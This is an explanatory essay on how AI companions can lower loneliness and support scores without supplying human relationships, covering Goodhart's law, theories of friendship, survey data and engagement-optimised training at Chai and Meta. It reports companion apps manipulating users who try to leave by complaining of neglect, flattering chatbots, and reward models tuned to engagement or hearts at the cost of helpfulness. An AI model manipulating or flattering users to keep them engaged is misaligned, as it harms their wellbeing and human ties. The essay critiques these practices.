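# When AI companions satisfy measures of wellbeing meant for human relationships

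## Measures of social wellbeing and how an AI can satisfy them

An AI companion is a chatbot or robot that people use for company, emotional support, friendship or romance. Some companies sell products for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, and many people talk to general assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. This kind of attachment predates today's technology. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. According to *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025), his secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet she asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

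Researchers and public bodies mostly judge AI companions with measures that psychologists designed for human relationships, such as how lonely or supported someone feels. Companies also measure how users rate a conversation and how long they stay in it. These measures were sensible signs of a good social life as long as good scores required other people.

In a hypothetical case, Tomasz, a 41-year-old warehouse clerk, has moved to a new city where he knows almost nobody. He fills in the UCLA Loneliness Scale, the standard questionnaire in the field, and scores 52 on a range from 20 to 80. For the next week he talks to a chatbot for forty minutes every night about his shifts and his sister's divorce, then takes the test again and scores 44. During that week he met no one new, ate lunch alone every day and phoned his sister once, as usual. Twenty years ago, a researcher who saw that eight-point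 fall might have guessed that Tomasz had found some company at work. Now that people can also talk to chatbots, the same fall is harder to interpret.

Tomasz's life has improved in that his evenings are less miserable, but the researcher probably had a further reason to care about his score. The score is a *proxy*, something people measure in place of what they care about. The *underlying good* is what the proxy is meant to track, here the value of having human relationships. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what that value consists in. Anyone who thinks it lies wholly in how relationships feel will see little wrong with Tomasz's score of 44. Everyone else needs to know why the score was linked to human relationships.

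### The main measures and what psychologists built them to detect

Daniel Russell, Letitia Peplau and Mary Ferguson published the first UCLA Loneliness Scale in 1978. The current version has twenty questions, such as "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" and "How often do you feel left out?", with answers from "never" (1) to "always" (4). None of the questions contains the word "lonely", which people are reluctant to apply to themselves. Large surveys often use a three-question version about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated.

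In this tradition, loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants, so a person can be lonely in company or alone without being lonely. The designers therefore needed evidence that the answers were related to people's social lives. In 1980 Russell, Peplau and Carolyn Cutrona compared students' scores on a revised version of the loneliness scale with their habits, and found that students with higher scores spent more time alone, ate dinner alone more often and had fewer close friends. Those correlations are a large part of the reason for treating a score as evidence about someone's relationships, but they come from students who had no chatbots.

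The wording of each question affects whether a chatbot counts. One of the twenty questions is about how often you feel you can find companionship when you want it. A person with a chatbot on their phone can honestly answer "always", since it is available even at three in the morning. Another is about whether there are people who really understand you, and a careful respondent would not count a chatbot as one of them. Tomasz needs to move only one step on eight questions to drop from 52 to 44, and the total does not show which questions changed.

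Some researchers and most pollsters use a single question instead. It is quick, and researchers can ask it of the same person several times a day. Pollsters can also ask people to judge what has changed their loneliness. The polling firm Verasight, in *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), asked 496 Americans how talking with AI chatbots had affected their loneliness. Ten percent said it was better, 5 percent said it was worse, 45 percent reported no change, and 40 percent had never used a chatbot. Among those who had used one, about one in six said their loneliness was better. To answer, respondents must guess how lonely they would have been without the chatbot, which is hard to know.

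A question can also name human groups. The Digital Wellness Lab's *Where Teens Find Belonging* (2025) asked teenagers how often in the past month they had felt they belonged to a community, such as a social group, a neighbourhood or a city. It is much harder to answer "every day" to this question based only on a relationship with a chatbot.

Scales of perceived support measure whether people believe help is available to them. The best known, which Gregory Zimet and colleagues published in 1988, has twelve statements about family, friends and a "special person", for instance "There is a special person who is around when I am in need." Psychologists prefer asking about perceived support to counting favours because this belief tends to predict mental health better than the amount of help a person has actually had. It used to depend on knowing somebody who would come. Elon University's Imagining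 the Digital Future Center found in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) that 59 percent of Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes agree that it gives them the support they need. They may well be right about advice at midnight but not about a lift to hospital, and a general question about "support" covers both.

Feeling heard is a narrower idea, and probably the one a chatbot satisfies most directly. Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver argued in 1988 that intimacy grows when people open up and feel that the other person understands them, validates them and cares about them. The Elon survey includes a question close to each of these. Of the AI companion users, 55 percent said that AI validates their feelings, 43 percent that it understands them as a person, and 36 percent that it cares about their wellbeing. In addition, 39 percent said AI understands them better than most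 people do. Between humans, feeling heard was decent evidence that someone had spent time and attention listening and might do so again, but a language model can write an attentive reply in seconds, to many users at once.

Companies have also used conversation length as a mark of a chatbot's quality. Long conversations between friends are a fair sign that both find the friendship worth having, because each gives up time to talk. With a chatbot, only the user gives up time. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the makers of XiaoIce, a Microsoft companion chatbot with more than 660 million users since its launch, measured long-term engagement in conversation turns per session. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2023 figure that users spent on average four times as long in conversations on Character.AI as with ChatGPT. Users could spend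 that long because they have found a good confidant, or because they are lonely and have free evenings.

User ratings are the most immediate measure. A user marks a reply as good or bad, or picks the better of two, and developers use those choices in training. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, point out that this assumes a preference expressed on the spot is good evidence of what will benefit the user in the long run. Companionship is a hard case for this assumption because the user feels relief during the conversation, when they can rate it, but the ratings would not show if they saw less of a friend over the next three months.

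### Feeling lonely tonight and being lonely in general

Momentary loneliness is how lonely a person feels right now. A researcher might measure it by asking Tomasz to rate his loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after a chat. General loneliness is how lonely he is across weeks and months, which the UCLA scale's "how often" questions measure. Momentary loneliness can fall while general loneliness barely changes. If the chatbot takes Tomasz from 70 to 40 every evening but he wakes up at 70 every morning, an experiment that compares his ratings before and after each chat will show a large benefit every time, even though he is about as lonely as before except in the evenings.

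Researchers have better evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness in the moment than that they reduce it lastingly. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) attributes the momentary relief to a partner that is always available and makes users feel heard, but warns that heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and make loneliness worse. Li and colleagues reviewed 58 sources and called the evidence that companion systems lastingly reduce loneliness "emerging". They found little evidence on whether the systems displace human relationships.

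A week, as in Tomasz's case, falls awkwardly between the two. The UCLA scale sets no time window, so a person who fills it in on a good evening may be reporting mostly on that evening. But enough good evenings may also make a person's life less lonely, and a general loneliness score should then fall.

The difference also matters for what people do next. The psychologist John Cacioppo compared loneliness to hunger, an unpleasant state that pushes people to get what they lack. If he is right, relief without company could remove that push, and Tomasz, comfortable at home, might turn down a colleague's invitation. But lonely people often expect rejection and behave accordingly, so it is no less plausible that relief would steady him enough to accept. Nobody can tell which will happen from a measurement taken just after the chat.

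### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind these worries comes from economics. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In the more familiar version, a measure stops being a good measure once it is used as a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this later rewording and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

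David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant have since separated four mechanisms by which this happens, two of which bear closely on companionship. In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a simple example. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers are often long, but a system that learns to favour length then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, friendship lowers loneliness scores, but lowering a person's score in some other way does not give them a friend.

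*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses "extremal Goodhart" for cases where optimisation pushes a system out of the range in which a measure correlated with what it was meant to measure. Psychologists learned that feeling heard correlates with friendship by studying human listeners, who get tired and sometimes disagree. An AI companion that is available at every hour and never asks for a turn to talk is well outside that range.

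The law is usually applied to people who target a number, but a new and easy way to change the number can make it a worse measure even when nobody is targeting it. In a made-up example, 100 of 1,000 lonely people make a close friend over a year, and 80 of those 100 see their loneliness scores fall sharply. Among the other 900, 45 see a sharp fall by chance. A researcher who knows only that someone's score fell sharply can infer a new friend with a probability of 80 in 125, or 64 percent. Now suppose that 300 of the 900 start using a chatbot and 120 of them see a sharp fall, while 30 of the remaining 600 see one by chance. Just as many people make friends as before, and nobody has cheated or changed the questionnaire, but the probability that someone with a sharp fall has made a new friend drops to 80 in 230, or about 35 percent.

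Deliberate optimisation adds to this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the problem mathematically. One can picture their setting by writing the measure as

M = G + D,

where G is the true goal and D the discrepancy, the part of the measure that has nothing to do with the goal. Someone who selects for a high M will get some mixture of high G and high D. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the result depends critically on the tail of D, that is, on how common very large discrepancies are. When they are rare, selecting for M can go on delivering G. Long tails favour Goodhart's law, because the extreme values of M then owe more and more to D. They call the law *weak* when over-optimising the measure is merely useless for the goal, and *strong* when it does harm.

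For companionship, D is whatever makes people feel accompanied when no one is accompanying them. A very large D was hard to get before chatbots, but a developer can now look for one systematically by training a model on ratings or conversation time. Whether the strong law applies is an empirical question, and it would require a mechanism by which optimizing for the measure damages human relationships rather than leaving them unchanged.

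### Television friends

Radio and television gave people some of the feeling of company before chatbots did. In 1956 the sociologists Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl described how audiences came to feel that they knew performers personally. They called this bond *parasocial*, meaning that it was one-sided and the performer did not know or care about the particular viewer or listener. One of their examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, a radio programme in which an unnamed woman spoke to each listener as though he were her lover. Horton and Wohl did not think such bonds were unhealthy in general. They thought most of the audience had them alongside ordinary social life, and they used the word "pathological" only for people who had replaced ordinary social life with these bonds.

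Half a century later, in 2009, the psychologists Jaye Derrick, Shira Gabriel and Kurt Hugenberg reported four studies of whether these bonds help with the need to belong, an idea they called *social surrogacy*. In the first, people said that they turned to their favourite programmes when they were lonely and felt less lonely while watching. In the later studies, which were experiments, recalling a threat to a close relationship usually made people feel more rejected and think less of themselves, but thinking about a favourite programme protected them from much of this. Thinking about a programme they just happened to watch did not, so distraction is an unlikely explanation. Derrick and colleagues left open whether the programmes satisfied the need to belong or only suppressed it.

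An earlier result raises more doubt about the measures. Using a large American survey, Satoshi Kanazawa reported in 2002 that people who watched certain kinds of television were more satisfied with their friendships, as if they had more friends or saw them more often. This correlation could have other explanations, but if Kanazawa's reading is right, people's answers about their actual friends were already influenced by the characters they watched on television.

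Unlike a television character, an AI companion answers the user. Kirk and colleagues list three features common to close relationships: each party's behaviour affects the other's outcomes, neither party is replaceable, and past interactions shape later ones. A soap opera gives its viewers none of these. A chatbot that remembers the user and adapts to them can give an impression of all three, and Kirk and colleagues argue that the user's perception makes the relationship significant, whether or not the AI reciprocates. The term "parasocial" still fits in that the AI is not known to care about the user. But AI companions can probably change scores on these wellbeing measures at least as much as television characters do.

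### Four outcomes for human contact

Tomasz's eight-point fall is compatible with at least four changes elsewhere in his life. The chatbot may *add* to his human contact, for example if he rehearses an awkward conversation with it and then has the real one. It may *fill a gap* by keeping him company on evenings he would otherwise have spent alone. It may *displace* human contact, so that he stops ringing his sister because he has already talked through his day. Or it may *devalue* human contact. He still rings his sister every week, but she interrupts and has problems of her own, and he ends the call thinking that the chatbot is better to talk to.

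| Outcome | Time with other people | How worthwhile that time feels |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds to human contact | Steady or rising | Steady or rising |
| AI fills a gap | Low before and after | Little change |
| AI displaces human contact | Falling | May not change |
| AI devalues human contact | May not change | Falling |

His loneliness score could drop in every row, at least at first, so a researcher has to measure his time with people and his satisfaction with them separately to tell the rows apart. Displacement and devaluation can occur together, and one may well lead to the other. They are also the two mechanisms that would turn a weak Goodhart effect into a strong one.

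Filling a gap and displacing contact are the hardest to separate, because the difference depends on what would have happened without the AI. *Substitution* means that an AI meets a social need that the person would otherwise have met with other people. Tomasz's diary shows no human contact before or after he started using the chatbot. The chatbot is still a substitute if boredom would have driven him to join a five-a-side football team by October, but not if he would have spent the autumn alone anyway. One person's history cannot show which would have happened, so a comparison with similar people who did not get the chatbot is needed.

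### How many people use AI for company

Figures for chatbot use vary widely, mostly depending on the question asked. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots (*Americans and AI 2026*). One in ten use them for emotional support or advice and 4 percent for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that 20 percent of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2 percent of those 65 and over, and 7 percent use them for companionship, compared with 1 percent of the older group.

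The Elon survey, three months later, counted 27 percent of adult internet users as AI companion users. Its much broader definition included people who chat with AI for amusement or personal advice. Only a fifth of the companion users had used a chatbot because they felt lonely, or 5 to 6 percent of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4 percent. When asked whom they would rather talk to, 59 percent of the companion users chose friends and family, 11 percent chose AI and 27 percent valued both similarly.

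People may also understate this use, or not think of it as companionship. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented personas. Only 11.8 percent chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0 percent used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when describing their chatbot in their own words. Some of that is role-play, and a user who calls a character "boyfriend" may mean it only as part of the story.

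The shares are larger among young people. In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33 percent of them had used AI as a companion. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, got a similar result in 11 countries. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports that more than a third of the adolescents and young adults said they had an AI companion, and that most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

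Gallup also found that around 93 percent of its respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. If both percentages refer to the whole sample, at least 26 of the 33 percent who use AI companions also have such a friend. That is roughly four in five of these young users, so only a minority can lack a strong in-person friendship. In most countries, users most often gave their AI relationship a medium rating, though almost half of the Australians with AI friends called theirs high quality, compared with only 12 percent of the Poles.

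In Gallup's data, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers could not tell whether lonely young people turn to AI, whether AI changes their social lives, or whether something else explains both. Zhang and colleagues found that users with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main use. This is consistent with lonely people turning to AI, but it does not rule out AI changing their social lives. Gallup also found that young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship, but the researchers could not say whether AI supplemented or replaced human relationships.

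## What human relationships are good for

Suppose a researcher followed Tomasz for a year and established that the chatbot had displaced some of his human contact. He now rings his sister once a month instead of once a week, he has turned down two invitations from colleagues, and he feels better. The researcher cannot tell from the diary alone whether he has lost anything, because that depends on what the calls and evenings out were good for. They might have been valuable for how they felt, because they met a psychological need, or in themselves. On another view, the loneliness he has escaped was useful because it would have driven him to look for company.

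### The feeling of connection

The simplest view is that relationships are good because of how they make people feel. This follows from what philosophers call a mental-state theory of wellbeing, which holds that something can make a person's life better or worse for them only by changing their experience. If that is right, an AI companion that reliably made people feel connected would give them what is good about relationships, and a loneliness score would measure that good almost directly.

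The best argument for this view starts from how bad loneliness is and how little human attention there is to relieve it. In *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem*, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2025) compares loneliness to a toothache of the soul and cites evidence that it raises the risk of heart disease, dementia and early death. Most people cannot pay for company, and no society has enough carers to give every lonely person a sympathetic listener every day. If a chatbot relieves someone's loneliness, the fact that no human did so seems a weak objection.

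The chatbot's words may also be better than what people usually get. Bloom describes a study that took nearly two hundred exchanges from a Reddit forum where doctors answer questions, and put the same questions to ChatGPT. Health professionals who did not know which answers were which rated ChatGPT's as empathic about ten times as often as the doctors'. The cognitive scientist Molly Crockett objected that such contests are rigged because they ask people to perform emotionless, transactional tasks as if they were bots. Her objection to this study is fair, since lonely people are not missing typed answers from a doctor they don't know. But on the feeling view, a companion only has to feel good enough often enough, even if a good friend would feel better.

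"Often enough" is still a demanding test, because the feeling has to outlast the conversation and survive changes to the product. In February 2023 Luka, Replika's maker, removed sexually explicit role-play from the app. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) reports that users found their companions "cold" and "a different person" afterwards. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that, when asked about various losses, Replika users said they would mourn their companion more than any other technology and less than only a beloved pet. Anyone who holds the feeling view must weigh that grief against the good feelings the companion provides.

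On this view, by contrast, displacement harms Tomasz only if he ends up feeling worse. His sister may miss the calls, but that is a harm to her, and no questionnaire Tomasz fills in will measure it.

### A psychological need

Unlike an unmet desire, an unmet need harms people whether or not they notice. A lack of iron, for example, can harm someone who feels no craving for it. In 1995 the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary argued that belonging is a need in this sense, and that it requires both frequent, pleasant contact with a few people and a lasting bond with them in which each cares about the other's welfare. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory also counts relatedness as one of three basic psychological needs, along with autonomy and competence. Relatedness means feeling connected to others, cared for by them and significant to them.

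This account is attractive because it explains why isolation seems to harm people's health as well as their mood. It also leaves open what can satisfy the need. Baumeister and Leary expected that one bond could partly substitute for another, as a new friend does for one who has moved away. A chatbot could therefore substitute for Tomasz's sister if it provided what she did. It certainly provides frequent, pleasant contact, but it is much less clear whether it provides a lasting bond with concern on both sides.

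*Self-Expansion Through AI* reports data from 467 American and British adults who talk to AI for social purposes. They were sorted statistically into five groups, from people who treated the AI as a tool to people who had an intimate bond with it. Average ratings of how far the AI satisfied their need for relatedness ranged from 2.67 on a seven-point scale in the most detached group to 6.00 in the most bonded. The grouping accounted for 34 percent of the variation in these ratings but only 4 percent of the variation in loneliness. The paper interprets this to mean that AI can meet relational needs in the moment without resolving a wider disconnection from people.

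That may be right, but the study's design explains some of the contrast. The relatedness questions were about how talking to the AI affected people's sense of closeness and care, and the researchers had formed the groups partly by how close people felt to the AI. One would expect that overlap to produce a steep rise in relatedness, whatever was happening in the rest of people's lives. The loneliness questions covered the previous two weeks in general. The most bonded group was the least lonely, but it had only about 30 members, and a single survey cannot show whether the bond was the reason.

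A deeper problem with testing this account by questionnaire is that people may lack something they need without noticing. Asking whether they feel close and cared for would only measure the feeling again. To test whether the need is met, researchers also have to look for harm from deprivation, such as worsening health or difficulty coping with ordinary life, among users who say they feel fine.

### The relationship itself

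In *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher who studies wellbeing, told Sventek that the best kind of friendship is good for its own sake. On this account, its value lies in things like being known, mattering to someone and caring for them. These are facts about two people, and either person can be wrong about them. For example, a man whose friends secretly despise him lacks some of that value even if he never finds out.

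The usual argument for this comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They could choose their experiences in advance, then float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were really writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life. If only experience mattered, we would have no good reason to refuse, so he concluded that other things matter too, such as actually doing things and being in touch with a reality that nobody built for us.

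People might refuse simply because they are attached to the life they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along, and close to half said they would stay. This weakens Nozick's argument but doesn't defeat it, since about half chose to leave for a real life that De Brigard had told them almost nothing about.

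The argument applies only partly to AI companions. People in Nozick's tank believe that their friends are real, whereas Tomasz knows he is talking to a program, so he isn't being deceived. But the program still isn't a friend. Nozick put his question to people who were outside the machine and understood exactly what it did. They are repelled partly by the prospect of being fooled and partly because nobody would be there. The second objection applies equally to users who know their companion is a program.

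Two other differences favour the chatbot. Nozick's machine takes over a whole life, while the chatbot takes forty minutes a night and leaves Tomasz free to ring his sister. Some of what happens in those forty minutes is also real, because the thoughts he has about her divorce are his own and he may understand it better afterwards. If Nozick was right, an evening with a chatbot lacks something that an evening with a friend has, but it may still be no worse than an evening alone.

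Knowing that a companion is an AI can also spoil the feeling. Several participants in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) described a lingering emptiness after intimate exchanges and doubted whether a bond built on imagination and algorithmic feedback could mean anything. Other users seem untroubled. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, even the most bonded group averaged 3.94 out of 7, just below the midpoint, when asked whether their companion could have experiences such as joy or fear. People can evidently become deeply attached without being convinced that their companion can feel anything.

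### The case for friendship with machines

If the relationship is what matters, we need to ask whether a machine can take part in one. The philosopher John Danaher has made the best-known case that it can, first in an essay that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies ran in 2017, and then in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019).

Danaher starts from Aristotle, who distinguished friendships of utility, of pleasure and of virtue. In a virtue friendship, two people share values and make each other better. Philosophers commonly add that such friends must be honest about who they are, treat each other as equals and spend time together in varied circumstances. Critics argue that a robot meets none of these conditions because it has no values to share, its signs of affection are a manufacturer's trick, it is too unlike us to be an equal, and it can do only a few things.

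Danaher answers that robots may come to meet these conditions, and that they seem especially likely to achieve varied interaction. His more radical reply is that we never observe a human friend's inner life either. We judge whether friends share our concerns by what they say and do over time and in different situations. If a robot's performance became as good and as consistent as a human friend's, we would have the same grounds for calling it a friend. He does not think the possibility of deception changes this, because human friends also deceive and betray each other.

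Danaher's case does not depend on winning that argument. Most human friendships fall short of Aristotle's ideal, and nobody thinks they are worthless. A tennis partner who lies about his job is still good company on court. Even if robots can offer only usefulness and pleasure, a friendship with one can be worth having, provided it does not cut people off from better friendships. Danaher thinks robots could even help with those. When an adult child has to do everything for a frail parent, it is hard for them to meet as equals, and a robot that took over some of the care might let them be friends again.

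Nick Munn and Dan Weijers go further and reject Aristotle's ideal as the standard. In *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good* (2025), they defend a more flexible conception of friendship and argue that the main objections to befriending an AI all fail. Their earlier conference paper, *Can we be friends with AI?* (2023), defines friendship as a relationship in which a clear majority of interactions are rewarding and the parties have positive intentions toward each other. This definition requires no particular emotions. They point out that a stoic friend may help a grieving person more than an emotional one, and that people with depersonalisation disorder, who may be unable to feel affection, can still understand what their friendships are worth and act to keep them. An account that required warm feelings would deny that these people have friends.

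This definition requires only that an AI aim at its user's good, and Munn and Weijers argue that developers can program it to do so. We might be more confident of its intentions than of a human's, since a program need not have conflicting intentions. They also reject the objection that a person and an AI are too unequal to be friends, because friendships between people with and without severe intellectual disabilities are plainly real despite being unequal.

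### Replies to the defenders

The reply to Danaher's point about performance is that a performance can be evidence of different things depending on what we know about the performer. An essay from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, compares AI with actors. We rely on behaviour to judge whether someone's affection is sincere, but we stop treating it as evidence once we know that the person is acting. Knowing how a chatbot produces affectionate sentences similarly undermines them as evidence of affection. Danaher could answer that the brain is a mechanism too. But we have a reason besides behaviour to think that other people feel what we feel, because they are built as we are. A language model is trained to continue human text, so it would produce affectionate sentences whether or not it felt anything.

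Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, approach the matter from the other side. They agree that a chatbot does not care about its user, but their main argument is that the user cannot sensibly be a friend to the chatbot:

1. Being someone's friend involves caring about their good for its own sake.
2. That only makes sense if they have a good of their own.
3. A chatbot does not have one.

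They explain the third step by comparing a car with a camel. Things can go well or badly for both: sand in the fuel line is bad for a car, and cyanide is bad for a camel. But whether a car is in good condition depends on what people want cars for, while a camel's heart and lungs serve the camel's own life. They think a chatbot is like the car. A collector may love a car for its beauty or history, but it would be very odd to keep it in good repair for the car's own sake.

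Unlike cars, chatbots talk as if they had interests. Lott and Hasselberger respond by imagining Lamentbot, a program that plays a character in despair so that therapists can practise. The software works properly when the character is miserable. What is good for the software depends on what its makers want, and what would be good for the character is part of a fiction, so neither gives the user someone to care for.

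This also answers a common comparison with pets, which often cannot return our care in kind. An animal has a good of its own, so caring about it for its own sake makes sense. However, the argument depends on its third step, and Lott and Hasselberger discuss only existing AI systems. Anyone who thinks that an AI has or could have experiences of its own will reject that step for such a system. Lott and Hasselberger still disagree sharply with Munn and Weijers, who note that Replika users feel bad about resetting their companions because of what it would do to the companion, and who count this as a positive intention on the human side. Lott and Hasselberger would consider it sincere care with no proper object.

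Misdirected care also has practical consequences. De Freitas reports an audit in which all five major companion platforms used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave, such as having the companion complain of neglect. These messages appeal to the user's wish to look after someone, and experimental evidence suggests that giving support affects loneliness, as receiving it does. De Freitas suggests that users may come to give the AI care they would otherwise have given to people, although nobody has tested this directly.

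One objection to AI companions concerns the company that runs them, and it applies whatever the AI is like inside. Danaher asked how a robot that serves its manufacturer differs from a human friend who betrays you. Lange answers that a friend who turns cold has to face you and account for it, and no outsider can change that friend overnight. A companion app's provider decides how the "friend" behaves and can change it at will, but takes no part in the conversation and does not have to answer for anything in it. Lange concludes that there is something wrong with designing products to invite trust and commitment on these terms, even if the AI behaves well.

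This is also a problem for Munn and Weijers's definition. They exclude con artists from friendship because a con artist lacks good intentions, whatever he feels. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship* argues that companies will program AI to hook people, at the expense of their other activities, because they earn more when people use it more. Munn and Weijers say a developer could leave such aims out, but that does not show that developers do. Munn and Weijers also treat people's continued payments for Replika as good evidence that they find it rewarding. Retention has the same weakness as conversation length, since people may keep paying because they are lonely.

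The two sides are closer on displacement than they sound. Munn and Weijers say that friendships with AI are valuable to the degree that they are rewarding and do not replace or deter more valuable relationships. Danaher accepts that it would be bad if an elderly person had only robots for company, but thinks it fanciful that anyone would force this on people. Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection* describes the work of the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who thinks it could happen without force. A care provider or government that can supply cheap digital companions has less reason to pay for human carers, and an older person might have spent each hour with a robot seeing someone instead. Whether this happens is a factual question that does not depend on how friendship is defined.

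### Loneliness as a signal

John Cacioppo's comparison of loneliness to hunger rests on an evolutionary argument. For most of human history, people cut off from their group were in danger and unlikely to leave descendants, so it helped to find isolation painful. Some experimental evidence supports the comparison. In 2020 Livia Tomova and colleagues reported that after ten hours alone, people craved company and a midbrain region responded to pictures of people socialising much as it did to pictures of food after ten hours of fasting.

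In his essay, Bloom applies this to AI. He argues that loneliness sends people out to find company and also makes them try harder with the people they already know, because it prompts them to ask what they are doing that drives others away. He compares loneliness to boredom, which used to push people to learn or make things. Phones now relieve boredom before it has that effect. He thinks that if AI companions relieved loneliness in the same way, many people would settle into isolation, and the young would lose the most because they still have social skills to learn.

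Bloom adds that companions tend to flatter, so a teenager whose AI always acts fascinated never learns to notice when he is boring someone. This problem and the loss of loneliness as a signal would need different remedies. A more candid companion would give the teenager better feedback, but it might relieve his loneliness just as well and leave him with as little reason to go out.

The strength of this argument depends partly on whether the signal works. The signal most plausibly works for someone like Tomasz, who has recently moved and has colleagues who invite him out. In people who have been lonely for years, the expectation of rejection may cancel it out. Bloom also makes an exception for people who cannot act on the signal, especially the elderly or cognitively impaired, for whom he thinks loneliness is needless suffering.

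The argument is also incomplete without one of the other accounts. A meal and an appetite suppressant both end hunger, but only the suppressant is worrying. If connection is just a feeling, an AI companion is like the meal, and a person who stops seeking company does so because their need has been met. If the good lies in relationships with people, the companion is closer to the suppressant. Bloom appears to accept the second view, since he told Nautilus that dealing with a real person has intrinsic value (*What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?*, 2025).

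### What would count as harm

The four accounts require different measurements, and the same result can be harmless on one account and serious on another. For example, Tomasz's fewer phone calls count against the chatbot by themselves only if his relationship with his sister is valuable in itself.

| What matters | Evidence that AI companions do harm | Not enough to show harm |
|---|---|---|
| The feeling of connection | People feel less connected over months, counting the time between chats and any grief when the companion changes | Less time with other people |
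| A met need | Health or everyday functioning gets worse, even in users who feel accompanied | Less time with other people, if health and functioning hold up |
| The relationship itself | People have fewer or shallower mutual relationships, or give and receive less care, even if they are content | A loneliness score that does not improve |
| The signal | People who feel relief make fewer attempts to meet others or mend quarrels | Relief in people who could not have acted on the signal |

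## Training chatbots on user ratings and time spent

Developers cannot train a chatbot directly on any of the four accounts of what relationships are good for. They use proxies they can record in millions of conversations, such as whether the user wrote back or pressed a thumbs-up button. Training on these proxies influences which replies users get, so any difference between a proxy and what is good for the user can affect how the chatbot behaves.

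### Conversation length at Chai

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with AI characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made these characters more engaging. Paying people to rank replies is slow and expensive, so the team looked for signs of interest that users already give as they chat.

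The main sign that a reply was engaging was that the conversation continued after it. Suppose the chatbot sends Tomasz ten replies before he stops writing. Under the setting that worked best, the first eight replies are labelled 1 and the last two are labelled 0, for "not engaging". Nobody checks why he stopped, so the last two are labelled 0 even if he stopped because his sister rang.

The team used these labels to train a *reward model*, a second, much smaller language model that scores replies. It estimates

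R(rᵢ) = P(yᵢ = 1 | rᵢ, u₁…uᵢ, r₁…rᵢ₋₁),

which is the probability that reply rᵢ would get the label 1, given the user's messages u and the chatbot's earlier replies r. The chatbot itself stayed the same. Each time a user wrote, it produced four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

Chai tested this by randomly assigning some users to the new system and others to the old one, which companies call an A/B test. Conversations became up to 70 percent longer. The team also ran a thirty-day test on new users, with reward models that predicted different things. One predicted whether the user would write back, and another whether the user would accept the reply without asking the app for a different one. These are the changes relative to having no reward model:

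| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at getting users to return, so conversation length was a flawed proxy even for Chai's commercial goals. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who talk longer and return are enjoying themselves, but did not measure whether users became less lonely or saw less of their friends.

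A reply like "It's late, why not ring your sister tomorrow?" tends to come near the end of a conversation, so a reward model trained to favour longer conversations could learn to give it a low score. The app would then send such replies less often, even though nobody had intended to discourage users from calling their relatives.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Training on approval can have the opposite effect on goodbyes. Users of Meta's AI assistant can add a heart to a reply they love, and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of the assistant with rewards for predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight given to hearts.

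In a live test, the version with the largest weight on hearts received 28 percent more hearts than the version with no weight on them. Its tone was more cheerful, and the increase was greatest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. A version with a smaller weight received 9.7 percent more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4 percent.

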